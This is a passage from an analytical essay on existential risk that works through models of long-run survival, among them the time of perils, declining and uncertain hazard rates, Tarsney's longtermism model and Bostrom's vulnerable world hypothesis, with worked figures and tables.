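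The last row of the table addresses the objection that present actions may have lasting effects. Eliminating all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth exactly *Nv*, because it adds *N* safe centuries before the future we would otherwise have had. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century forever is worth only five ninths of a century, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries. Eliminating the risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it. How long an effect lasts can vary widely. In Muñoz Morán's examples, an election might reverse a law restricting computing power after five years, while a shield in space could protect Earth from asteroids for thousands of years.

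Thorstad illustrates the effect of these assumptions with a biosecurity cost estimate from the researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1% of its level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. At their highest estimate of the risk, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents. If humanity also faces a total risk of 20% per century, the price rises 400-fold to $50, and if the cut lasts only for this century, it rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so whether biosecurity is more cost-effective under that background risk depends on how long the cut lasts.

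### The time of perils

A pessimist can keep the high estimate for this century and adopt a lower one for later centuries. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a progression that might be familiar on many worlds. A species discovers science, gains the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale, and quickly builds devices that can alter its world. Some civilizations limit what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The time of perils hypothesis applies this picture to humanity. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period.

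In Thorstad's version, humanity faces a risk of *r* in each of *N* dangerous centuries, including this one, and a lower post-peril risk, *r*ₗ, in every century after them. A civilization that has just come through the dangerous centuries has a future worth

V_SAFE = *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ.

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* again raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*. But humanity must also survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries before it can enjoy the safe future, and it does so with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹. Multiplying these together gives the part of the action's value that comes from the safe future:

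*r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ *f* V_SAFE.

The centuries before safety add *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ], which is always less than *fv*. Any astronomical value must therefore come from the safe future. With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, Thorstad's totals include these:

| Post-peril risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

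(His prose attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16.)

The time of perils must be short for the risk that follows it to have much effect on the value of acting now. If it lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving it. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day but will probably live a long, happy life if they survive the danger. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is about 4 in 10³⁶, and the person would do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

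Sittler had found the same pattern with less extreme numbers. If the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, halving this century's risk adds about 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected survival. In the Simple Model, it would add half a century.

The formula also partly restores the intuition that a greater danger deserves more attention. For a given *f*, the factor *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. If the perils last two centuries, raising the assumed risk from 2% to 20% makes the same fractional cut about eight times as valuable, because there is more risk to remove and humanity still has a good chance of reaching safety. If they last fifty centuries and the post-peril risk is 0.01%, raising the assumed risk by the same amount lowers the value of the cut from about 7.5*v* to 0.1*v*. Thorstad's conclusion that pessimism weakens the case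 for mitigation therefore does not hold when the time of perils is short.

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported. Pessimists blame the present danger on new technology, and since later technology will be more powerful, their reasoning could equally suggest that the risk will rise. He doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or space settlement would reduce it far enough and soon enough, and he leaves aside whether AI might.

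### How low the later risk must be

Even the best case in Thorstad's table falls far short of the futures in Bostrom's estimates. A post-peril risk of 0.01% gives an average survival of about a million years, a thousandth of Bostrom's billion. For an even chance of surviving a billion years, which is ten million centuries, the constant risk has to satisfy

(1 − *r*ₗ)^10,000,000 = 1/2.

The solution is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per century, or one in 14 million. The next table gives the average survival time and the chance of lasting a billion years for this and some other rates.

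| Constant risk per century | Average survival | Chance of surviving a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 years | 10⁻⁴³⁶⁴⁸ |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 billion years | 50% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 billion years | 90% |

A risk of 20% per century would have to fall by a factor of almost three million to give even odds of surviving a billion years. If it fell that far after two dangerous centuries, the 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 230,000*v*, even with no growth in value. A civilization that needs ten billion years to gather and use its resources would need a risk ten times lower, about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per century, for the same odds.

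A commenter on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* guesses that a civilization could reach a state in which existential risk is about one in a million per century, roughly the rate at which it might meet aliens. The guess excludes the risk that we live in a simulation and someone shuts it down. This risk is extremely low compared with present estimates, but a civilization that faced it forever would almost certainly not last a billion years. The expected value is still better than that chance suggests, because the civilization would survive on average a hundred times as long as it would at a risk of 0.01% per century.

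All these figures assume that the rate is known and never changes again. The odds of survival can be much better if the rate keeps falling, or if it might turn out to be far lower than expected.

### From post-peril risk to subsequent ruination

Suppose the perils end when humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects. The chance of surviving the dangerous centuries, (1 − *r*)ᴺ, is then *p*, the probability of avoiding the first three classes of existential risk. The post-peril risk determines *q*, and V_SAFE is the value of good maturity, *M*. Thorstad's decisive term becomes the earlier formula *dM*, where *d* is the increase in *p*.

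There is some reason to expect the two moments to be close together. Sittler considers Bostrom's picture, in which humanity draws technologies from an urn and some of them could destroy humanity. If the urn is bottomless, each draw brings a new danger, however many humanity has already survived. Technological maturity would end the drawing, because humanity would have developed all the major feasible technologies and survived their use. Reaching that point could still be very unlikely. If it requires developing 500 technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.7%.

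The perils could also end before maturity. Humanity might bring its most dangerous technologies under control in two centuries and then take a thousand more centuries to reach maturity. At a post-peril risk of 0.01% per century, it would have about a 10% chance of going extinct before then. Under the two-stage model this risk counts as post-peril, but it belongs in *p*, because extinction before maturity is not subsequent ruination.

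The time of perils could also continue after maturity. A newly mature civilization might still occupy only one planet and be divided among rivals with mature weapons. If humanity faces five centuries with a 20% risk each and reaches maturity after the third, the last two alone give a *q* of 36%, even if the risk afterwards is zero. An estimate of the post-peril risk therefore gives an estimate of *q* only when combined with a date for maturity.

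The larger difference is that these models treat every catastrophe as extinction. Thorstad does this because many of the estimates he examines do the same, because the value left after other catastrophes may be small, and because including them would complicate the mathematics. He accepts that readers may take his conclusions to apply only to extinction. Muñoz Morán relaxes most of the model's other assumptions but still assumes that nothing of value follows a catastrophe, because dropping that assumption would require a completely different approach.

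Sittler writes the value of each future period as the probability that humanity still exists, multiplied by the number of morally relevant beings and the average value of their lives. Extinction reduces the probability to zero. A permanent, repressive world regime instead lowers the average value of lives, and a failure to settle space lowers the number of beings. Either can happen without making extinction more likely, so a survival probability alone does not capture these losses.

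A mature civilization that aliens confine to its home system would therefore count as a survivor in Thorstad's models, and so would one under a permanent tyranny. Suppose that after maturity, the risk per century is 10⁻⁸ for extinction and 10⁻⁶ for some other permanent ruin. The civilization then has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction for a billion years, but about a 1 in 24,000 chance of avoiding every kind of ruin.

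## Risk that falls over time, and uncertainty about the rate

Any constant risk per century, however small, makes ruin certain eventually. But a mature civilization's risk might keep falling, or be constant and far lower than most people guess. These two possibilities can account for nearly all of a civilization's chance of escaping ruin, even for someone who thinks neither is very likely.

### When endless survival is possible

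Let *r*ₙ be the risk in century *n*, and suppose it is always below 1. The chance of surviving every century is

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

This product is above zero exactly when the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + … is finite. The reason is that when a risk *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so each century lowers the logarithm of the survival chance by roughly that century's risk. If the risks add up to infinity, the logarithm falls without limit and the survival chance goes to zero, but if their sum is finite, the logarithm levels off and some chance remains.

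The table compares four civilizations that all start with a risk of 10%.

| Risk in century *n* | Sum of all risks | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Chance of lasting 10 million centuries | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Infinite | 1 in 38,000 | Practically zero | 0 |
| 10%/*n* | Infinite | 59% | 19% | 0 |
| 10% × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ | 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 10%/*n*² | 0.16 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

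In the third row, the risk shrinks by a tenth each century, so nearly all the danger comes early. After fifty centuries, the remaining risks add up to only about half a percent. In the second row, the risk falls to 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5%, which is too slow to prevent eventual ruin. Each tenfold increase in age cuts this civilization's chance of survival by about a fifth. Even so, for the first 15,000 centuries or so, it is more likely to have survived than the civilization in the third row. If the future lasts a billion years and value builds up evenly, its expected value is about 21% of *V*. Whether a civilization has a positive chance of lasting forever is therefore a poor test of how much a finite future is worth.

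Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) and later writing that, to survive indefinitely, humanity needs to cut the risk per century by some constant fraction every century, as in the third row. He thinks this may well take a deliberate and permanent commitment. Such a cut is enough but not necessary, because Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, gives a family of slower declines that also leave a positive chance of lasting forever. The last row of the table closely resembles one of them. In that row, the risk falls by 75% from the first century to the second, but by only 2% from the hundredth to the next.

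Eubanks also compares declining risks by converting them into an equivalent time at the starting risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth each century exposes a civilization to about as much danger as ten centuries at the starting risk, and halving it each century is equivalent to about two. If the risk starts at 20% per century, the civilization's chance of surviving forever is 11% in the first case and 64% in the second.

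These results don't hold if some part of the risk never falls. Adding a permanent risk of one in a million per century to the third row reduces the chance of lasting a billion years from 36% to about 1 in 60,000. Eubanks illustrates the problem with hard drives. Someone who adds one backup drive a year and replaces any that fail has about a 29% chance of keeping the data forever, even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing every year. But the drives must fail independently. If something such as a giant comet has any fixed yearly chance of destroying them all at once, the data will eventually be lost.

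According to Eubanks, a single community that cannot rely on copies has to keep getting better at predicting its surroundings, because a pattern that has always held may turn out to be part of a more complicated one. It is hard to see how a technologically mature civilization could do this forever. It could go on learning, but it would already be near the limit of its capabilities, so its defences could not keep improving at the same rate, and its risk may well level off.

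The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking suggested to Ord that, for humanity to last, the risk must either decline or start out very low. Even if the risk never fell, a civilization facing 10⁻⁸ per century would have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. The harder problem is that nobody knows where the risk would level off.

### A constant rate that nobody knows

Suppose someone has 90% credence that a mature civilization would face a constant risk of 1% per century, and 10% credence that the risk would be one in a billion. On the first hypothesis, the chance of lasting ten million centuries is practically zero. On the second, it is 99%. The overall chance is therefore about 10%.

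Each civilization in the example faces one of the two rates for its whole life, so the chance of survival must be calculated at each rate before averaging. Averaging the rates first is a mistake because it gives a risk of 0.9% per century, which no civilization in the example faces. At that rate, the chance of lasting ten million centuries would be about 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰⁰.

The estimated risk also falls with time, even though neither possible rate does. A civilization facing a 1% risk will probably not last long, so every century of survival is evidence for the lower rate.

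| Centuries survived | Credence in the 1% rate | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 77% | 0.77% |
| 500 | 5.6% | 0.056% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |

Statisticians see the same effect in mixed populations. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) combines a group whose failure rate is constant with another whose failure rate rises with age. The population's overall failure rate still falls at first, because members of the constant-rate group fail early and leave the others behind, but it later rises. Surviving for centuries can therefore lower a civilization's estimate of its risk even if it has done nothing to become safer, and even if its risk is rising.

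The economist Martin Weitzman made the corresponding argument about discount rates in 1998. Suppose the correct annual discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. At 1%, a benefit 200 years away gets about 14% of its face value, and at 5% it gets almost nothing. The average of the two weights is about 7%, which is what a single rate of 1.35% would give. For a benefit a thousand years away, the equivalent single rate is 1.07%. The effective rate approaches the lowest rate considered possible as the time horizon grows. A hazard rate works like a discount rate, so most of the expected value of the far future comes from the case where the hazard rate is the lowest plausible one.

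The argument requires the unknown rate to stay constant. Suppose instead that each century independently has a 90% chance of carrying a 1% risk. Then the averaged rate of 0.9% is correct, and long survival is practically impossible. In an intermediate case, a civilization in the one-in-a-billion state has a one-in-a-million chance each century of slipping permanently into the 1% state. Its chance of lasting ten million centuries then falls from 99% to less than 1 in 20,000. Long survival therefore requires a low risk from everything that could go wrong, including the loss of whatever keeps the risk low.

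### What could justify a very low rate

A long record of survival is only weak evidence that the risk is very low. If a civilization's risk were 3/*n* per century, it would have about a 5% chance of surviving *n* centuries, so surviving that long is strong evidence only against higher risks. By the same standard, ruling out rates above 7 × 10⁻⁸ per century, the level that gives even odds of lasting a billion years, would take more than four billion years of survival. Learning is fast in the last table only because the example includes no intermediate rates. A thousand centuries of survival are strong evidence against a risk of 1% per century, but they hardly distinguish a risk of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁹. The centuries before humanity had dangerous technology are even weaker evidence about the risk after maturity.

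Another way to use the record is Lindy's law, the observation that things which do not perish naturally, such as technologies, tend to have longer futures the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies it to how long signals from alien technology might last. If the expected remaining life is *a* times the current age, then lifetimes follow a power law. The hazard rate at age *L* is then

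(1 + 1/*a*)/*L*.

This has the same form as 10%/*n*, so it rules out endless survival, and it is at least ten times as high. If *a* is 1, the chance of reaching *m* times the current age is 1/*m*². A civilization that is 100 centuries old would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of lasting until it is ten million centuries old. Even with a very large *a*, the chance could not exceed 1 in 100,000. Lindy's law therefore supports the idea that risk falls with age, but it implies that a billion-year future is very unlikely. However, the law generalizes from things that could not redesign their own defences, and it is unclear whether to count a civilization's age from the first cities, from maturity or from some other point.

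*Universal Doomsday* (2013) gives a reason to distrust optimistic estimates. Suppose long-lived civilizations contain vastly more individuals than short-lived ones. Most individuals in a long-lived civilization are born late in its history. If such civilizations were common, a randomly chosen individual would almost certainly have been born late in one. Finding ourselves early is therefore evidence that few civilizations last.

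How much this matters depends on how many dangers one thought possible beforehand. In one version, every civilization faces the same unknown number of independent threats. Suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving each one. If each number of threats is initially 0.8 times as probable as the number before it, the expected number is four, and the argument lowers the chance of long survival from 71% to 56%. If the factor is 0.95, the expected number is nineteen, and with *R* at ten billion the argument lowers the chance from 34% to about five in a million. The drop is so large because, as the number of threats rises, its initial probability now falls more slowly than the chance of surviving them all. These results assume that one can treat oneself as a random draw from all the individuals who ever live, which philosophers dispute. But a newly mature civilization would also be very early in its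 possible history, so anyone who accepts this assumption should expect a higher *q*.

Very low rates therefore need support from some account of how the civilization works, such as that it has no dangerous technologies left to discover or that its institutions correct their own errors. The chance that this account is wrong limits how confident anyone can be. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument for a rate of one in a billion should not put the chance of ruin over a billion years at 1%, because the other 10% of their credence may be on much higher rates.

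### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney asks how low the long-run rate must be before work on the far future does more good than the best near-term charity. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health gains 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health, while spending it on reducing existential risk slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now.

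His estimate of that increase is deliberately low. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he estimates that the grant would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks the true figure could easily be several orders of magnitude higher.

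The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A negative event destroys the civilization that the grant helped save. A positive one creates a civilization where there would have been none, for instance when another intelligent species evolves on Earth or aliens arrive. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that the benefit lasts *t* years is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. The value of having survived is the extra value in each year multiplied by this chance, summed over all years.

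One of his two models is the expanding civilization described earlier, in which the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Settlement begins a thousand years from now, each star supports 300 million people, and growth slows once settlers leave the Milky Way for the emptier space around it. In the other model, humanity stays on Earth with about today's population, for at most 500 million years. The table gives the value of the grant in each model as a multiple of the value of the public health spending.

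| Nullifying events per year | Value with space settlement | Value on Earth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 5.9 |

With space settlement, the grant does more good than public health if the rate is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. Over parts of the range, a tenfold drop in the rate makes the grant about ten thousand times as valuable, because the civilization lasts ten times as long and settles up to a thousand times as many stars. If civilization stays on Earth, the rate has to be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, and even a rate of zero makes the grant only six times as good as public health. Tarsney thinks the chance that another intelligent species evolves might exceed this threshold by itself. The Earth-bound result depends heavily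 on his low estimates. If the grant reduced the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ and the future Earth produced a hundred times as much value as today's, a rate of 0.6% per year would be low enough for the grant to do more good.

Only the negative events correspond to subsequent ruination. Positive events reduce the value of saving humanity without ruining anyone, as a high *W* does. Tarsney assumes that positive events occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per year. The rest of *r* is the risk of later catastrophe, which he finds very hard to estimate. A civilization that had survived another thousand years would have some evidence that its dangers were not extreme, and spreading through space would protect it against natural disasters. But people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us now. He sees no clear reason to exclude rates as high as 10⁻³ or as low as 10⁻²⁰.

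He therefore uses minimum credences instead of single estimates. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of large-scale space settlement below 1 in 1,000. He says the same of the chance that, if settlement happens, the rate is 10⁻⁶ or lower. With those two credences alone, the grant is worth at least 47 times as much as public health. He also proposes at least a one-in-a-million chance that each settled star will power computers running 10²⁵ happy minds, which raises the multiple to about 10¹¹. As in Weitzman's argument, the most favourable hypotheses determine the result even at very low credence.

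If expected value is all that matters, the case for working on the far future survives, but Tarsney is uneasy that it may rest on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. He suggests testing a choice by discarding the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and raising that probability until the ranking changes. On pessimistic views, the grant's advantage might depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On optimistic views, one might have to discard outcomes with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before public health comes out ahead. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the more extravagant scenarios might deserve a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but Tarsney considers that overconfident.

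Much of the smallness comes from the size of the grant. Its effect of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is $1 million's share of a one-percentage-point change, whereas a decision by humanity as a whole would produce the whole change. The credence in a low rate is a separate factor and need not be small. Someone with 10% credence in very low rates has good reason to think a mature civilization could last, whatever they conclude about small grants.

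Tarsney also concludes that we should perhaps plan on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions, because at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per year, 99% of the grant's value arrives within about a million years. He adds that a substantial credence in rates below 10⁻¹⁰ would change this.

### More than one dangerous period

A mature civilization might also be safe most of the time and face great danger now and then. Muñoz Morán models this with "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by long periods of low risk. Escaping a dying sun might be one, and meeting powerful and hostile aliens another. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. He also models a risk that declines exponentially towards a floor:

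*r*(*t*) = *r*₀*e*⁻^λ^ᵗ + *r*∞,

where *r*₀ sets the size of the part that declines, λ is the speed of the decline and *r*∞ is the floor.

The next table shows some of his results for an action that cuts existential risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the present world.

| Risk over time | Constant value | Cubic growth | Rise to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
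| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Two filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

A second filter reduces the action's value by only about a fifth compared with a single time of perils. If that filter comes after maturity, it counts towards *q*, and in this example subsequent ruination makes little difference to the case for reducing risk today. Many filters would make a much larger difference, since a civilization that faces a 20% risk once every million years has about a 1 in 10⁹⁷ chance of lasting a billion years.

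The exponential decline adds very little in these results, presumably because the default decline is too slow to lengthen the expected future much. Muñoz Morán also proves that if the risk settles at any level above zero, the expected value of the future is finite in all his models of growth, even if the universe lasts forever. The proof does not cover risks that fall to zero, such as the 10%/*n* schedule. In an endless universe, a civilization on that schedule is certain to be ruined, but its expected lifetime is infinite.

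These models calculate what follows if the risk falls, but not whether it will. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines one popular argument that it will. The argument is that most of the present danger comes from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and that if humanity instead builds powerful AI that shares its goals, that AI will also remove the other dangers and keep them away. Bernard breaks the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority on these grounds into 18 premises, which cover the present danger, the power of AI to reduce it, the value of the future and the right moral theory.

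Bernard assigns no probabilities to the premises, but he considers all of them controversial to some degree and thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable. Someone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. If 18 independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that they all are is 15%, and at 75% each it is about 0.6%. But these premises are not independent, and Bernard accepts that the argument may not need every one of them. He also notes that humanity might reach safety without AI, through space settlement or other technology.

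Bernard's doubts affect *q* less than they might seem to, because several of the premises are about why the risk is high now. One such premise is that AI that shares human goals is much harder to build than AI that does not. If this is false, the case for urgent work on AI risk is weaker, but a mature civilization is no more likely to be ruined. The premises that matter for *q* are that something can reduce every kind of existential risk to a very low level, and that it can keep the risk that low for as long as the civilization might last.

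## Whether mature technology makes a civilization safer

Two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting ruination to be unlikely concern technology. The first is that a mature civilization has few dangerous technologies left to discover. The second is that, with superintelligent minds or advisers, it can foresee dangers and act on them. Both reasons are plausible, but each covers only some of the ways technology can ruin a civilization.

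### Emptying the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Building a nuclear weapon happens to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, hundreds of people would probably each have destroyed a city.

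Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

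He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable in his sense without facing any existential risk. He also mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe, which is the one that matters for *q*.

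A civilization that survives to technological maturity no longer has to fear that its next discovery will destroy it by accident. It can also build every feasible defence, which ends any vulnerability that existed only because a weapon arrived before its defence. This second benefit makes the argument stronger than Bostrom's short statement of it, which mentions only that fewer dangerous technologies remain to be discovered.

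Some weapons may have no feasible defence. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons might be an example. A world with such a weapon stays vulnerable for as long as it keeps the technology, and he allows that destruction may have the advantage "even at technological maturity". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies, from state risk, which comes from having them. Maturity ends transition risk but leaves state risk at whatever level it has reached.

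The table applies this distinction to the kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom lists.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What could remain after maturity |
|---|---|---|
| A technology carries a hidden risk of accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Accidents from things the civilization has the means to do but has never tried |
| Mass destruction becomes too easy | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | The whole danger, if no defence is feasible and nobody can stop every attempt |
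| Powerful actors gain from destruction | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy can wipe out by striking first | The incentive to strike, as long as there are rival powers |
| Many small harms add up | Global warming several times as severe as the real one | The incentive to do harm, unless a harmless substitute is as cheap |

Easy mass destruction would be especially hard to survive over a long period. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the future contains 10¹⁶ lives. If each of those people had the means to end civilization, there would be at least an even chance that nobody ever did so only if each person's chance of doing it were at most about 7 in 10¹⁷. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual.

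Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, and the number might lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers helps only if the original number was enough and half of it is not. If the possibilities are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 7.5%. Bostrom makes an exception for radically re-engineering human nature worldwide, which is hopeless today but which a mature civilization could do.

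### Whether the urn is ever empty

A civilization could reach technological maturity without drawing every ball from Bostrom's urn, because he also counts scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as technologies. It could have the best possible factories and spacecraft but have tried only a tiny fraction of possible ideologies, and an untried one might ruin it.

Dangers also depend on circumstances. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed methods of causing immense destruction that are nearly impossible to govern. He first thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology determined whether such recipes exist, but he changed his mind. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on what existing immune systems can fight off.

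To illustrate how hard a recipe for ruin could be to spot, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers it. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release oxygen. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could start a fire that spreads across the planet.

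A mature civilization would know its chemistry, but it would presumably keep changing its bodies, minds and surroundings, and a technique that was harmless in the old conditions could be a recipe for ruin in the new ones. A long history without disaster would be limited evidence of safety, because chance events produce only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the system can search for the dangerous ones directly.

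Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, on which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities would make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees the two as points on a continuum. In a friendly world, *q* could be low even if the urn were never empty, whereas in a vulnerable one, a civilization that had emptied the urn would still need a lasting way to prevent people from using what it had drawn.

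### Wisdom and foresight

Sagan thought that humanity is in danger because "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord quotes him with approval in *The Precipice*, and describes humanity as a collective agent in its infancy, which could acquire civilizational virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it grows up. A group can have properties that its members lack, so humanity might become much more patient even if the average person does not.

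Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow dramatically or how it would lower the risk by the required factor. He tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would act for everyone, whereas each nation now acts mostly for itself. But a nation with 5% of the world's population would then be acting for only twenty times as many people, and the two largest nations, which each have more than 15%, for less than seven times as many. Patience might grow through citizens' assemblies for future generations or officials with a duty to protect them. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could make impatient people accept great sacrifices for the far future, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

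Safety need not improve in step with the number of people a decision-maker takes into account, although the argument about unity assumes that it roughly does. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a worldwide loss of 100. A country with 5% of the world's people would gain only 5 from it, and so would not pay for it alone. A united humanity would pay, and if the safeguard worked perfectly, the risk would fall to zero. A twentyfold rise in the stakes can therefore lower the risk by much more than a factor of twenty, or not at all if no safeguard exists.

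Thorstad also sets a stricter test than a low *q* requires. He asks whether the risk will fall within a few centuries, because reducing risk today is astronomically valuable only if the time of perils is short. But *q* depends only on the risk after maturity, however long it takes to get there. Thorstad also leaves aside the argument that artificial intelligence will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, because he says it raises questions too difficult for one paper. Bostrom's appeal to superintelligent foresight is an argument of this sort, and it does name a mechanism.

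The mechanism's effect depends on whether ignorance is the problem. In a pure accident, even well-coordinated decision-makers go ahead with a technology because they wrongly expect its benefits to outweigh its harms. Better prediction would prevent this. During the Cold War, however, everyone knew about the danger of nuclear war. The nuclear powers still spent well over $10 trillion on their arsenals, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Superintelligent advisers might have found an agreement that the diplomats missed. But both sides would have had such advisers, who would also have given a government bent on conquest better plans for achieving it.

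Bostrom concedes that foresight is useless if no effective action is available, but he expects a mature civilization to have effective actions against a great range of risks. One example is a scheme he calls the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers step in. If this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output, and a mature civilization could presumably do it better and more cheaply. The scheme could stop nearly all attacks by individuals, but it would not stop a war between two states that both ran such systems, and whoever controlled one could use it to impose a lasting tyranny.

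### Why richer societies buy more safety

Economists have offered a more precise account of how the risk might fall. Some of them believe that pollution follows an "environmental Kuznets curve", rising as a poor society industrializes and falling once it is rich enough to care more about clean air than about further consumption. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) applies the same reasoning to existential risk. Thorstad considers this argument one of the best for the time of perils.

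The model divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption goods, *C*, and one that produces safety, *H*. Each sector's output depends on its technology and its workers. The existential risk at any time is

δ*C*^ε^*H*^−β^,

where δ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. Suppose ε is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling both outputs then raises the risk by 15%. To keep the risk level each time consumption doubles, safety output has to grow 2.8-fold. Growth alone therefore makes this society less safe, unless it moves workers and researchers into the safety sector.

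A society that allocates its resources optimally would shift them towards safety as it grows richer, for two reasons. Each further increase in consumption adds less to people's welfare than the one before, and as life improves, people have more to lose in a catastrophe. While the society is poor, it accepts rising risk in exchange for consumption. Later it shifts so heavily towards safety that risk falls exponentially towards zero, so risk follows an inverted U over time. Humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years if the benefit of extra consumption declines fast enough and ε (how strongly consumption raises risk) is not too much larger than β (how strongly safety spending lowers it). Aschenbrenner suggests that we may now be near the dangerous part of the curve, advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety.

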